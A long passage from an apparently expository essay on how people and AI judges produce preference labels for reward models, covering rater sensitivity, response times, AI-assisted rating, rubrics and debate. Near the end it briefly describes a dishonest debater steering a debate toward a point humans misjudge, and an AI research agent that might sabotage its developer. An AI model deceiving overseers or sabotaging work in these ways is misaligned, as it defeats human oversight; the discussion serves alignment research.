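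Researchers who run choice experiments face the same problem, which they call scale heterogeneity. Davis, Burton and Kragt (2016), in *Discrete choice models*, explain that such experiments can identify only the product of sensitivity and preference. They agree that researchers should allow sensitivity to vary, but warn that doing so can hide other differences. In their simulations, one group had real preferences and the other chose at random. A researcher who let λ differ between the groups could wrongly conclude that both had the same preferences, because random choices look like choices the first group would make with a λ close to zero. Similarly, a reward model with a flexible λ could attribute the majority's values to raters who have no opinion.

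Researchers design the options in choice experiments, so they can include the same price or travel time in both easy and complex questions, and they can assume that people value it equally in each. Developers who use preference labels often lack this advantage. Medical accuracy, for example, may be hard for ordinary raters to judge in nearly every comparison, so the developer has no easy case to compare against.

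Correcting for low sensitivity can also amplify a bias that raters share. When only 40% of raters choose the better answer, the fitted reward gap is −0.4. A developer who divides it by 0.25 to correct for low sensitivity gets −1.6, which favors the worse answer more strongly.

Horter and colleagues avoid this by setting λ separately for each label. An AI judge estimates the probability D that the rater's choice reflects a cognitive bias, and the label gets

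λ = σ(k(θ − D)),

where θ sets how much suspected bias is tolerable and k sets how sharply λ falls beyond that point. A label with a low λ has less influence on the fit. When three biased labels oppose one correct label, the correct answer gets the higher reward only if its label has more than three times the λ of each biased one.

With this adjustment, the trained model gave the correct answer 67.6% of the time, compared with 1.8% when λ was 1 for every label. Other fixed values of λ did no better, which makes sense because changing every label's influence equally doesn't change which answer the labels favor overall.

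The gain depended on how accurately the judge identified each type of bias. On the 21 types it identified with more than 85% accuracy, the share of correct answers rose by more than 80 percentage points. On the four types where it was right less than 55% of the time, the share rose by at most 1 point. Horter and colleagues also needed questions with known answers to tune k and θ and to correct the judge where it tended to pick the wrong side. The method makes good use of an AI judge that recognizes a mistake, but such a judge already has much of the information missing from the labels.

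### What a fast answer means

Response time and stated confidence might supply some of that missing information. *ResponseRank* compares each rater's response times only with that rater's other times, since some people are faster than others. It sorts the comparisons from fastest to slowest and trains the reward model to put larger reward gaps between the two options when the choice was faster. In simulations, it matched an ordinary reward model while using 61 to 83% as much data.

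The method did less well with real response times from MultiPref, a data set in which four of 227 raters judged each pair of answers. Using response time didn't improve the reward models' results on a separate benchmark, perhaps because the recorded time included explaining choices and answering other questions. Using raters' own statements that a preference was slight or clear added 0.6 percentage points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.41). Using agreement among the four raters added 3.0 points. *Beyond the Binary* (2024) also reports an improvement from building estimated disagreement into the training of a reward model.

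Agreement among raters can help, but it is measured from the same choices, so it has the same ambiguity. A 62% split on the complex pair would be treated as a weak preference, although the true gap is 2. Some methods shrink the learned gap when raters disagree, hesitate or say they are unsure. That is correct if the answers are nearly equal, but if the difference is large and hard to see, the developer should make the learned gap bigger.

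Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, start from a psychological model of how people decide. Evidence builds up toward the better answer at an average speed equal to the reward gap Δ, with random fluctuations, and the rater decides when it reaches a threshold a. This gives

P(better answer) = σ(2aΔ) and average time = a·tanh(aΔ) / Δ,

where tanh is a function that levels off at 1 as its input grows. Response time is most useful for strong preferences. With a = 1, a gap of 2 gives the better answer 98% of the votes and a gap of 3 gives it 99.8%, which a developer would struggle to tell apart from votes. The average decision time falls from 0.48 to 0.33 units, a much clearer difference.

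Sawarni and colleagues prove that their method needs far less data than learning from choices alone when the gaps are large. The method also did better in their experiments, including one with real images, but they simulated all the response times with the same psychological model that the method assumes.

The threshold a represents the rater's caution, and the method can confuse it with the strength of a preference. It estimates the gap by counting each choice as +1 or −1 and dividing the average choice by the average time. The result is Δ/a, which equals the gap only if a is 1. Here is what it gives for three raters when the true gap is 1:

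| Rater | Threshold a | Chooses the better answer | Average time | Estimated gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless | 0.5 | 73% | 0.23 | 2 |
| Typical | 1 | 88% | 0.76 | 1 |
| Careful | 2 | 98% | 1.93 | 0.5 |

The careless rater makes the most mistakes but seems to have the strongest preference. Sawarni and colleagues note that learning Δ/a is enough for most purposes when a is unknown. This holds if a is constant, because it then rescales every gap equally. Comparing each rater only with themselves, as *ResponseRank* does, would remove steady differences between raters, but it wouldn't help with a rater who becomes careless when the questions get hard.

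*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* tests how useful response time is, using data from an existing experiment with known correct answers. Twenty-five people made 31,854 choices about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. Sensitivity varied sixfold between people, which shows how uneven λ can be even on a simple task. A single choice gave almost no information about how much closer one bar was than the other. Response time gave a little, averaging 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest.

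In that experiment, though, choices were hard mainly because the options were close, so slow answers indicated small gaps between them. But raters may also answer quickly when they overlook a difference. Someone who misses the medical error in the frank Answer B may choose it and feel sure, and a method that treats speed or confidence as a sign of strong preference will then give the mistake extra weight.

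Experts with time and reliable sources can judge some of the same pairs, which helps to tell hard comparisons from close ones and can also give a rough estimate of λ. Suppose that, on pairs with similar gaps, ordinary raters choose the better answer 62% of the time and experts 88%. These rates correspond to gaps of 0.5 and 2, which suggests that ordinary raters are a quarter as sensitive as experts on such pairs. If experts consistently reverse the ordinary raters' verdict on a factual matter, such as the medical claims in Answer B, a shared lean is a more likely explanation than lower sensitivity.

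## When an AI helps the rater

A panel survey interviews the same people year after year. To save time, interviewers often read out last year's answer and ask, "Last time you said you worked as a nurse. Is that still the case?" This keeps people from describing an unchanged job in new words, which would look like a job change. But Annette Jäckle and Stephanie Eckman reported in 2019 that people who are shown their earlier answer tend to accept it. Saying yes is also less work, because saying no leads to questions about the new job.

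Raters who work with an AI are in a similar position, except that the answer on the screen isn't their own. In the dying father case, an AI model might recommend Answer B, write a critique of both answers, or fill in a checklist for the rater to review. If the model points out B's medical error, a rater without medical training can judge a comparison they couldn't have judged alone. But if it misses the error and rates B favorably, the rater has one more reason to choose B.

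AI help can make a hard question easier, or it can replace the rater's errors with the AI's. The second outcome is harmful even if the number of errors stays the same, because averaging across raters removes only random errors. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which people who corrected pre-filled labels made more systematic errors, while people who worked alone made more random ones. Agreement among raters is a poor check on pre-filled labels, since raters can agree by accepting the same suggestion.

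### Four ways to misuse a suggestion

Suppose an AI scores B's accuracy at 6 out of 7, and a rater working alone would have given it 3.

*Anchoring* means staying too close to a first suggestion. The rater starts from 6, has doubts and settles on 5. *Over-trust* means accepting a suggestion because an AI that seems competent made it, so the rater enters 6 without checking. *Under-trust* means dismissing a suggestion because it came from an AI. If the AI had correctly scored B at 2, a rater who dislikes AI might have ignored that score. *Confirmation bias* means favoring evidence for what one already believes. The rater looks up B's medical claims, finds that the first three are true, and stops before reaching the false one.

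An experimenter could partly separate these effects by telling raters that the 6 came from a random number generator, which should remove over-trust but may not remove anchoring. Confirmation bias affects how people look for evidence and interpret it, so giving raters more time for research could make them surer of a wrong answer.

### Checking figures that an AI filled in

Beck found that raters correct fewer labels when they have to supply the right value in an experiment with 2,784 people. Each rater saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Above each table was a figure for a certain year and type of emission, supposedly extracted by an AI, and the rater had to decide whether it was correct. The researchers had written these figures themselves, imitating mistakes that language models make on such tables, so they knew which ones were wrong.

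The researchers randomly varied three things. Half the raters had to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggestion, while the rest could reject it without giving a correction. The first three suggestions were either all correct or all wrong. Half the raters could also earn a £0.75 bonus by being among the most accurate 10%. Everyone then judged the same seven tables, four with wrong suggestions and three with correct ones, and only these seven counted.

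Raters who had to enter the right figure rejected fewer suggestions. They missed more errors but raised fewer false alarms, and their accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%, though the difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for raters' characteristics. The paper's abstract reports the missed errors but not the accuracy. Because four in seven suggestions were wrong, accuracy could rise only if the false-alarm rate fell by at least a third more than the miss rate rose. So the requirement probably did more than discourage effort. Raters who have to enter the right figure must look for it, and some may have found that the AI's figure was correct.

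Whether the AI's first three suggestions were right or wrong made no clear difference, which counts against the idea that people judge an AI by first impressions. But raters who missed the early errors had no reason to become suspicious. The bonus didn't matter either, perhaps because it was small and few people could expect to win it.

Beck and colleagues call raters' attitudes toward AI the strongest predictor of performance, ahead of demographic traits. A week before the task, 1,230 of the raters had answered six questions about AI and automation. Those with a lower opinion of AI raised more false alarms, but they caught more errors and were more accurate overall. However, the mix of items favored skeptics. Rejecting all seven suggestions would have earned a score of 57%, compared with 43% for accepting them all. With an AI that is right nine times in ten, the same skepticism could lower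 accuracy.

The kind of error mattered far more than pay or first impressions. Raters caught 82% of errors that involved a wrong digit, and about 77% of those where the figure belonged to another year or type of emission. They caught only 31% of the errors that required them to understand the rules for what counts, although those rules were on every screen. One correct suggestion also required specialist knowledge of two ways to count emissions from purchased electricity, and only 21% of raters accepted it. So on hard items, raters both accepted wrong suggestions and rejected a correct one. Every rater saw suggestions, so we can't tell whether they would have done better without them.

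### Twenty minutes of research

The emissions tables contained the answer, but for many hard questions, raters have to find the relevant facts themselves or ask the AI for them.

In an early study of this kind of help, Samuel Bowman and colleagues (2022) found that people who could talk with an AI model answered difficult questions better than either people or the model alone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed those conversations in *Confirmation Bias* and found that, on a test of factual knowledge, people who got a question right had sent the AI fewer messages on average (4.5) than people who got it wrong (5.6). People who sent none did best. This suggests that people answered the questions they knew and accepted the AI's answers to the rest.

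That strategy can do better than either partner alone, even if nobody examines an argument. Suppose someone knows 30% of the answers and accepts the AI's answer to everything else. If the AI is right 70% of the time on any kind of question, the pair will get 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 79% right. But once the AI also knows everything the person knows, the pair does no better than the AI alone.

The reanalysis fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, because people also ask more about questions they find hard. And it doesn't explain the rest of the 2022 result, which came from questions about stories too long to read in the time allowed. On those questions, the number of messages was unrelated to accuracy.

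Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments on questions about law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers, and the AI was right on 75% of them. In the first experiment, 192 people discussed four questions each with an older OpenAI model. People who only talked with it were right 69% of the time, significantly less than the AI alone. Those who first read AI-written arguments for both answers were right 73% of the time, about the same as the AI.

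The longer version of the paper, *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), reports that people who read arguments for both sides moved less toward the AI's preferred answer and were more accurate on questions where that answer was wrong. These questions made up only a quarter of the total, so a four-point overall gain would require a gain of about 16 points on them if nothing else changed. The researchers had not planned this comparison, and the overall gain was not statistically significant. In 20 of the 72 cases where people answered correctly although the AI's original answer was wrong, the AI had switched to the right answer during the conversation. In 40 others, people got the AI to contradict itself, worked out the answer from several of its replies, or did both.

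The second experiment came closer to professional work. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions. For every question, they estimated how likely each answer was, read an explanation by GPT-4, revised their estimate, and researched the question online for about 20 minutes before giving a final estimate. They knew the AI was usually but not always right. Half of the freelancers also received six AI-written suggestions about what to check. Accuracy was 73% with the suggestions and 74% without them. On the questions the AI got wrong, experts thought only 39% of the suggestions would help a non-expert.

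After their research, people in both groups were more confident in the AI's answer, even when it was wrong. Several explained that they had found nothing to contradict it. A second wave of participants, who earned $15 for each correct answer, showed the same pattern.

Recchia and colleagues interpret this as confirmation bias. That seems likely, since good research should on average lower people's confidence in a wrong answer. But the AI may have been wrong on the questions where the most accessible web pages are misleading, and those pages would mislead unbiased researchers too. Having people research those questions without seeing the AI's answer would test this. Ten people worked through the full set with no AI help, and they also averaged 73%. Two of them outscored all 106 participants in the main experiment, but two others scored 50% and 58%, and the group is too small to support a conclusion.

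### Where people and AI make different mistakes

In a review that Recchia and colleagues cite, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues examined 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to outperform both when people were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

Even so, people and AI can help each other if they make different mistakes, which researchers call *complementarity*. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, published by Shi, Christ and colleagues in October 2026, reports the largest test of this on safety-related work. The test collected 35,613 judgments from 416 raters on 3,957 items. The tasks included detecting lies by AI models, spotting unsafe plans and checking facts. Three raters judged each item in each condition, and the most common answer counted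 as the human answer. Without help, people were right on 62.5% of items, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet was right on 65.3%.

| | Sonnet right | Sonnet wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People right | 49.8% | 12.7% |
| People wrong | 15.5% | 22.0% |

Someone who always knew which source to believe would be right on 78% of items. Sonnet's mistakes overlapped less with people's than with those of a second AI model, Google's Gemini, so a human opinion adds something that another AI's doesn't.

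The 12.7% overstates what a real system could gain. Some of those correct answers must be lucky guesses. On yes-or-no items, random guessing would be right on about half of the items the AI gets wrong, but nobody could tell in advance which half. Shi and colleagues also chose tasks on which a test model scored below 70%, so that people would have errors to correct, and a more accurate AI would leave fewer.

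The researchers tried two kinds of help. In one, Sonnet offered up to three possible answers with short reasons, in random order. In the other, Gemini split the task into parts and filled in those it was confident about. The table shows people's accuracy with each kind of help minus accuracy without help, in percentage points.

| Help | Where that AI was wrong | Where that AI was right | Overall |
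|---|---|---|---|
| Several possible answers | −16.1 | +7.3 | −0.8 |
| Task split into parts | −14.4 | +11.5 | +2.0 |

The overall differences are small, but Sonnet's suggestions made people much worse on the items that Sonnet got wrong. They were right on about 37% of those items without help and only 21% with it. Always picking the correct answer when either Sonnet or the person had it would give about 78% accuracy with unassisted people, but only about 72% with assisted ones. A reward model trained on the assisted answers would learn Sonnet's mistakes as answers that people had approved, yet a developer who looked only at the last column would think that splitting the task into parts had improved the labels.

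Offering alternatives did not prevent this. On two of the tasks, when the answer Sonnet ranked first was wrong but another on the list was right, raters who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% and 16% of the time. They didn't know which answer was ranked first, so they can't have been deferring to Sonnet's ranking. Perhaps Sonnet's arguments for the wrong answer were more persuasive, or the items misled people and AI alike. Where Gemini split up the task, it often left people little to do, filling in 96% of the parts on questions about cultural knowledge.

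The raters worked in separate studies, and the records don't show that the researchers assigned them to conditions at random, so differences between the groups could explain some of the results. The AI helpers also couldn't search the web, although the comparison models could on two of the eight data sets. On one of these, which tested facts, accuracy was 26 points lower among people who saw the list of answers, though better helpers might have done less damage.

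### When the AI is the rater

Many developers leave people out and have an AI compare the answers. Tests that survey researchers use on people can also expose weaknesses in AI judges. Li (2025), in *Old Experience Helps*, had three sizes of Llama 3.1, a 2024 model from Meta, classify 816 biomedical papers by their main contribution. Li then reordered the options, changed which letter went with which option, and asked what the main contribution was *not*. Between 5% and 25% of the labels changed, with larger models changing less. In the rarer categories, about half the labels that matched the experts' were unreliable by these tests. (The reversed question is also harder to understand, so some of those changes may reflect confusion about the wording.)

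Repeating the questions would have missed the problem, because Li set the models to give their single most likely answer. An identical question should therefore nearly always get the same label, even when that label is only slightly more likely than another. A person with such a slight preference would probably change their answer if asked enough times.

In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) had seven open models compare pairs of jokes, cities, isotopes, and people whom a runaway car might kill. The models saw each pair in both orders and with four wordings. Some choices went in circles. One model would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. Choices remained inconsistent even within a single order and wording, so order and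 wording weren't the only causes.

Chawla and colleagues propose that a model switches between several internally consistent rankings. When one model judged which of two cities had more people, Denver came third in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one. In Enke and Shubatt's lottery experiments, complexity mostly made people's choices noisier, but these models made persistent mistakes about particular items. Collecting more answers from the same model would not remove those mistakes. On the harder task of comparing the half-lives of isotopes, four models showed several rankings. The other three had one each, which the researchers describe as uninformative.

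Uneven choice sensitivity could explain part of this. Their test assumes that if X usually beats Y and Y usually beats Z, then X beats Z at least as often as the more frequent of those two wins. In the example from *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, the expert's dense explanation is hard to compare with anything, so it breaks this rule even though there is only one true ranking. But lower sensitivity alone can't produce a full circle like the one with the athlete.

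An AI judge can also fail to reflect the disagreement among people. In the runaway-car dilemma, human choices fitted three rankings. The most common, with 59% of the weight, protected children and pregnant women, while another, with 26%, protected law-abiding people of high status. Google's Gemma 4 31B had a single ranking, similar to the first. If a developer used it in place of human raters, the minority view would disappear from the labels. The comparison is uneven, though, because the human data pool many people and Gemma is one model.

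An AI judge that starts each comparison in a new conversation should be free of fatigue and contrast effects. But it still relies on surface cues, as its preference for flattery showed.

### Ninety-two pairs of research proposals

AI judges are most useful to developers if they can handle comparisons that are hard even for experts. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether they can, using AI safety research proposals all written by Claude Opus 4.6. Experienced researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores.

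Before the discussion, researchers agreed on which proposal was better only about 53% of the time, little more than chance. Afterward, agreement was 68% among strong preferences. Some disagreements were about how well a technique would work, but others arose because someone had misread a proposal. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs with scores at least two points apart, which left 92 pairs and raised agreement to an estimated 77%. These are the clearer cases, so the test provides little evidence about comparisons that still divided the experts.

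Claude Fable 5, the best model in August 2026, matched the researchers' preference on 60% of the pairs, and almost all the other models were statistically indistinguishable from chance. With so few pairs, each score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance, although both were among the top models on general tests of AI agents, so general ability evidently doesn't guarantee good judgment of this kind.

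Some of the errors may be systematic. Fable 5 was right on 69% of 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different research questions. If those pairs are among the 92, it was right on only about 4 of the other 18, in which both proposals answered the same question. Random guessing would average 9. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that models give too much weight to how directly such proposals answer the question.

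### Keeping the rater's own judgment

The freelancers in the second experiment by Recchia and colleagues answered every question before they saw a suggestion, an obvious remedy for anchoring, and still became surer of the AI's wrong answers. The experiment had no comparison group that skipped this step, so answering first may still have helped somewhat. But the freelancers started out close to 50–50, and a guess gives someone little reason to resist a confident explanation. The remedy should work better for raters who know something about the subject.

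A developer can save the rater's first answer, given before seeing the AI's view, as a separate label. This preserves corrections that the rater might then abandon. If a nurse first chooses A because B contains a medical error, then switches to B on the AI's advice, the developer can see the change and have a doctor check the claim. The drawback is that the rater has to do all the work of judging before getting any help.

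Making corrections easier should help raters report more of the AI's errors, though Beck and colleagues' results suggest that it also produces more false alarms. They recommend having one group judge whether each suggestion is right and another supply the corrections. This seems like a good arrangement because the second group can also catch the first group's false alarms, although nobody rechecks the errors that the first group approves.

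Showing raters arguments for both sides has weaker support. In the first experiment by Recchia and colleagues, it seemed to help when the AI was wrong, but a list of alternatives with short reasons did not protect the raters in Shi and colleagues' study. Formal debates between AI models develop the same idea but depend on further assumptions about how people answer. Showing raters the evidence without the AI's verdict is more promising. Shi and colleagues cite a fact-checking study by Rishub Jain and colleagues in which raters who saw only search results and evidence relied on the AI more appropriately than those who also saw its conclusion. For the dying father, that would mean showing a passage from a medical reference next to B's claim and letting the rater notice the conflict.

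The last option is to let the AI judge most items and send only some to people. This improves on using the AI alone only if the selected items include more cases where only people are right than cases where only the AI is right. Shi and colleagues tested 260 combinations of data set, confidence measure and type of help. Even when they picked the best selection rule after seeing the results, the combined answers averaged 0.3 points below the better of the two sources.

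Selection fails because neither Sonnet's stated confidence nor agreement among the three human raters predicts mistakes well enough. Given one item that Sonnet got right and one that it got wrong, its confidence was higher on the right one about 73% of the time, where chance is 50%. The raters' agreement was higher on the item they got right 64% of the time. Selecting by confidence also keeps people from seeing the AI's most confident mistakes. If the AI is highly confident that B's medical claims are correct, no doctor will see them unless the developer also sends people a random sample of the AI's high-confidence items.

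## Breaking a hard question into easier ones

A developer can replace a hard question with several easier ones and combine the answers, which researchers call *decomposition*. In the case of the dying father, a doctor could check the medical claims in Answer B, one rater could judge which answer is kinder, and another could judge which tells the family more. The developer would then combine these judgments into a single preference label.

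The argument for decomposition has four premises: the hard question splits into parts that cover everything important, people can answer those parts reliably, their answers combine into the right answer to the original question, and people don't all make the same errors, so extra answers can correct mistakes.

In the father's case, combining the answers is the weak point. Suppose B is more informative, but A is kinder and more accurate. If each quality counts for one point, A wins two to one. But a serious medical error in B might make its detail worthless, while a trivial one might not matter. Someone also has to decide how much kindness is worth compared with frankness, which was the hard part of the original question.

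### Ten answers that all have to be right

Suppose a conclusion depends on ten parts, and people answer each part correctly 95% of the time. If the errors are independent, all ten answers will be correct only 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60% of the time. Raters who could answer the whole question correctly 70% of the time would do worse if it were split into these parts.

The developer could correct some of these errors by asking several raters about each part and taking the majority answer. The table shows how often all ten majority answers would be correct if each rater is still right 95% of the time.

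| Errors on each part | One rater | Three raters | Very many raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters err independently | 60% | 93% | nearly 100% |
| All raters are wrong on the same 2% of parts, and err independently on the rest | 60% | 79% | 82% |
| All raters make the same errors | 60% | 60% | 60% |

A small shared weakness is enough to limit what extra raters can achieve.

The 60% figure applies when one wrong answer ruins the conclusion. If the answers are added into a score, a single mistake matters less, but errors in the same direction accumulate.

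### Asking one thing at a time

Survey designers have a rule of asking about one thing per question. "Is Answer A warm and informative?" is a *double-barreled question* because it asks about two qualities. A is warm but not very informative, so one rater might say yes because it is warm while another says no because it is vague, and the developer can't tell which quality either had in mind.

"Which answer is better?" also involves several qualities, but it calls for one overall judgment, so a rater can prefer an answer despite its harsh tone. Splitting the question gives the developer more detail, though the original wording isn't necessarily a mistake.

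Survey researchers have also compared check-all-that-apply lists with separate yes-or-no questions about each item. *Comparing Check-All and Forced-Choice Question Formats in Web Surveys* (Smyth, Dillman and colleagues, 2006) reports 16 such comparisons among students at Washington State University. Students checked an average of 4.1 options on the lists but said yes to 5.0 of the separate items. The difference was statistically significant in 15 of the comparisons. On the web, students spent about two and a half times as long on the separate items.

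Smyth and colleagues concluded that lists encourage satisficing. Among students who answered the lists quickly, the order of the options significantly affected answers to eight of ten questions, and students chose options more often when they were near the top than near the bottom. Among slower students, order significantly affected answers to only one question. The slower students also checked more options (5.6 against 3.7), but this is weaker evidence because checking more boxes takes longer.

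The separate questions might have encouraged students to say yes to everything. To test this, the researchers added a "don't know" or "neutral" option to two of the questions, but the new options didn't draw answers away from "yes". This suggests that undecided students weren't saying yes to be agreeable, but students who would never choose a neutral option might still have had a habit of agreeing.

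The difference between the formats extends beyond these students. Callegaro, Murakami and colleagues (2015), in *Yes–no answers versus check-all in self-administered modes*, reviewed many experiments and found that the format changed endorsement by a factor of 1.42. Nicolaas, Campanelli and colleagues (2015), in *Revisiting “yes/no” versus “check all that apply”*, repeated the comparison with a sample of British adults and concluded more cautiously that some factors may limit the quality of yes-or-no answers, and that the yes-or-no format may not always perform the same way in person, by telephone and online.

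Smyth and colleagues had no records to check the answers against, so getting more yes answers doesn't necessarily mean getting more accurate ones. The tweet experiment has the same problem, so Eckman and colleagues overstate the evidence when they call it a clear example of a survey finding that improves training data. Developers could run a better test by planting known errors in AI answers and giving raters either a checklist or separate questions. They could then count the errors raters caught and the false alarms.

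### When the parts add up to too much

In *Decomposition Can Harm the Accuracy of Behavioural Frequency Reports*, Belli, Schwarz and colleagues (2000) asked 87 employees of a survey center how many telephone calls they had made at work. Some answered a single question, while others answered separate questions about each month, day or region. The researchers then checked the totals against telephone bills.

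| Calls | Error with one question | Error with split questions |
|---|---|---|
| Local, six months | −21% | +189% (by month) |
| Long-distance, six months | −12% | +82% (by month), +116% (by region) |
| Long-distance, one week | +135% | +308% (by day) |

Splitting the question increased overreporting in every comparison. Each group had only 11 to 15 people with usable records, so some of the differences could be due to chance, but the result for local calls is hard to attribute to chance. People who answered month by month reported nearly three times as many local calls as they had made.

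Belli and colleagues explain that people who can't remember each call have to estimate, and that estimates tend toward the middle. People therefore guess too low for large categories and too high for small ones. They overestimated local calls by an average of 137 over six months, or about 23 a month. Overestimates accumulate when six monthly estimates are added together, whereas random errors would partly cancel out.

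*Subadditivity in Memory for Personal Events* reports a related failure. People's estimates for the parts of a category can add up to more than their estimate for the whole, even when the parts don't cover the whole category. The total then depends on how finely the researcher divided the question.

Splitting a question can also help. Belli and colleagues describe an experiment, published by Geeta Menon in 1997, in which people kept diaries for a week and then reported how often they had done various things. Splitting the questions made reports of irregular behavior, such as drinking from a water fountain, more accurate because it helped people recall particular occasions. For regular behavior, such as washing their hair, their reports were more accurate when they started from their usual rate.

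Raters rarely have to count past events, but they can also have to choose between looking for an answer and guessing. Suppose a developer asks how many factual errors each paragraph of an answer contains. A rater who can look up the claims may find more errors by going paragraph by paragraph. A rater who can't may guess one per paragraph, so a ten-paragraph answer will seem to have ten errors. Splitting a question is therefore more promising when it leads raters to check evidence than when it leads them to make more guesses.

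### Fifty-one lawyers and thirty tasks

Many developers now use rubrics to break quality into separate criteria. *JudgmentBench* tested whether rubrics written by legal experts work better than asking which of two answers is better. Fifty-one lawyers, with a median of ten years' experience, judged AI answers to 30 legal tasks, such as drafting a reply brief or summarizing a credit agreement. Each rubric had between 2 and 26 criteria.

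The researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 write an "excellent", a "good" and an "intermediate" answer to each task. The instructions varied six qualities together, including analytical depth, precision and willingness to take a position. For each task, a lawyer either scored all three answers with the rubric or compared them in pairs, alternating between the methods from task to task. The lawyers produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 comparisons.

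| | Comparisons | Rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Individual judgments that matched the intended order | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Correlation of the pooled ranking with the intended order | 0.91 | 0.15 |
| Median time per evaluation | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

Random guessing would give 50% in the top row and 0 in the middle row. The gap is much wider in the middle row because pooling comparisons amplifies a modest advantage. The lawyers made about 17 comparisons for each pair of quality levels in a task. If each comparison is independently right 67% of the time, the majority will be right about 93% of the time.

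Pooling rubric scores helps only if the rubric covers what makes one answer better than another. When the researchers compared answers of different quality on individual criteria, about three-quarters of the comparisons were ties, mostly because both answers met the criterion or both failed it. Hiring more lawyers to apply the same rubrics would not add the missing criteria.

When GPT-5.4 scored answers with the rubrics and its points were combined, the resulting rankings matched the intended order only 42.7% of the time, which is worse than chance. GPT-5.4 gave better answers more points but also deducted more from them for faults. Ignoring the deductions improved its rankings substantially but made little difference to the lawyers' rankings.

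#### How much of the advantage was length?

The comparisons have a serious weakness, because the answer meant to be better was also the longer one in 99.3% of pairs. In a follow-up, the researchers took 300 pairs that twelve of the lawyers had already judged and replaced the worse answer with a new version longer than the excellent one. When the same lawyers judged the pairs again, they chose the excellent answer in 43.7% of them, down from 70.3%.

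If being longer helps an answer as much as being shorter hurts it, the midpoint estimates what would happen at equal length:

(70.3% + 43.7%) / 2 = 57.0%.

That is 7 points above chance, down from 20.3 before the change, so about two-thirds of the original advantage was associated with length. The new result is close to the 54.2% for rubrics, although nobody repeated the rubric scoring with the lengths reversed. Some of the effect of length may be legitimate, since a longer legal analysis can cover more exceptions. Rewriting the weaker answer may also have improved it.

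The intended order of the answers is also an imperfect standard. GPT-5.4 picked the intended winner in 69 of 100 pairs of excellent and good answers, and in 67 of 100 pairs of good and intermediate ones. When comparing answers, lawyers with four to seven years' experience chose the intended winner 74% of the time, but those with at least twenty years chose it 56% of the time. The most experienced group had seven people, so the difference may be chance, but they may also have been less impressed by long answers.

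Finally, the test avoided the trade-offs that make many comparisons hard. All six qualities were meant to rise or fall together, so lawyers seldom had to weigh, say, precision in one answer against clarity in another. Comparisons had a similar advantage when AI judges evaluated answers with mixed strengths, but lawyers weren't asked to judge those answers. The study is good evidence against assuming that an expert's rubric captures expert judgment, but much weaker evidence that comparisons work better on the hardest questions.

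#### Results that favor rubrics

Rubrics have done better in some research on training. As *JudgmentBench* notes, Vijay Viswanathan and colleagues reported in 2025 that models trained with rubrics followed instructions better than those trained with preference-based reward models. In 2026, Anisha Gunjal and colleagues reported that, in medicine and science, rubrics produced better models than overall scores on a rating scale did.

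These results don't contradict the lawyers' results, because they measure how good a trained model is, while the lawyers' results measure whether raters recover an intended order. Gunjal and colleagues also compared rubrics with scores, not with choices between two answers. The kind of task probably matters too, since an instruction to write fewer than 200 words and include two examples is easy to split into checks, but the strength of a legal argument isn't. *JudgmentBench* didn't test which method trains better models for legal work, but researchers could do so by training one reward model on the lawyers' rubric scores and another on their comparisons.

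Rubrics also show where an answer went wrong, which a single choice between answers can't do. *JudgmentBench* suggests a compromise, still untested, of using a rubric to prepare raters for an overall comparison. In the father's case, a rater could see the doctor's verdict on B's medical claims before choosing between the answers. The rater could then treat the error as decisive or minor, instead of subtracting a fixed number of points.

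### Letting AI systems choose the parts

In *debate*, a method that Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems break down the question themselves. One defends an answer and the other attacks it. They keep narrowing their disagreement until a person can settle what remains, and training rewards the debater that wins.

Suppose one debater, Alice, claims that everything in Answer B about the father's illness is correct. Her opponent, Bob, disputes the survival rate. Alice cites a study, and Bob replies that it included only patients under 50. The rater can now settle the dispute without medical training by reading one sentence of the study.

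Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, compare debate to the board game Go. One game between strong players is evidence about which side had the better position, even though it follows only one of many possible sequences of moves. Similarly, if both debaters foresee where each argument leads, one short debate can stand in for an enormous process in which people judge every argument and counterargument.

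But the debaters also choose which question the person has to answer. Suppose a true claim depends on ten parts, and people independently get each one wrong 5% of the time. They have a 40% chance of getting at least one wrong. A dishonest debater who can find that part will steer the debate toward it and win, even if people would have answered the other nine correctly.

#### The assumption of good human input

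Buhl and colleagues describe how a developer might use debate in a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe for a particular use. Their example is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it. One of their main assumptions, "good human input", is that people, or a model that imitates their judgments, reward correct answers reliably enough on the questions they judge in debates.

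The researchers expect random errors to average out during training, so they worry about systematic ones. People might be wrong in predictable ways, and the model might imitate them badly. The researchers suggest testing people's judgments in areas such as math, where the correct answers are known, but accept that the results may not carry over to other subjects. They also don't know how low the error rate would have to be. They expect good human input to be among the hardest parts of the case to establish, even though they exclude questions that involve value judgments, which would include whether the father should hear his prognosis.

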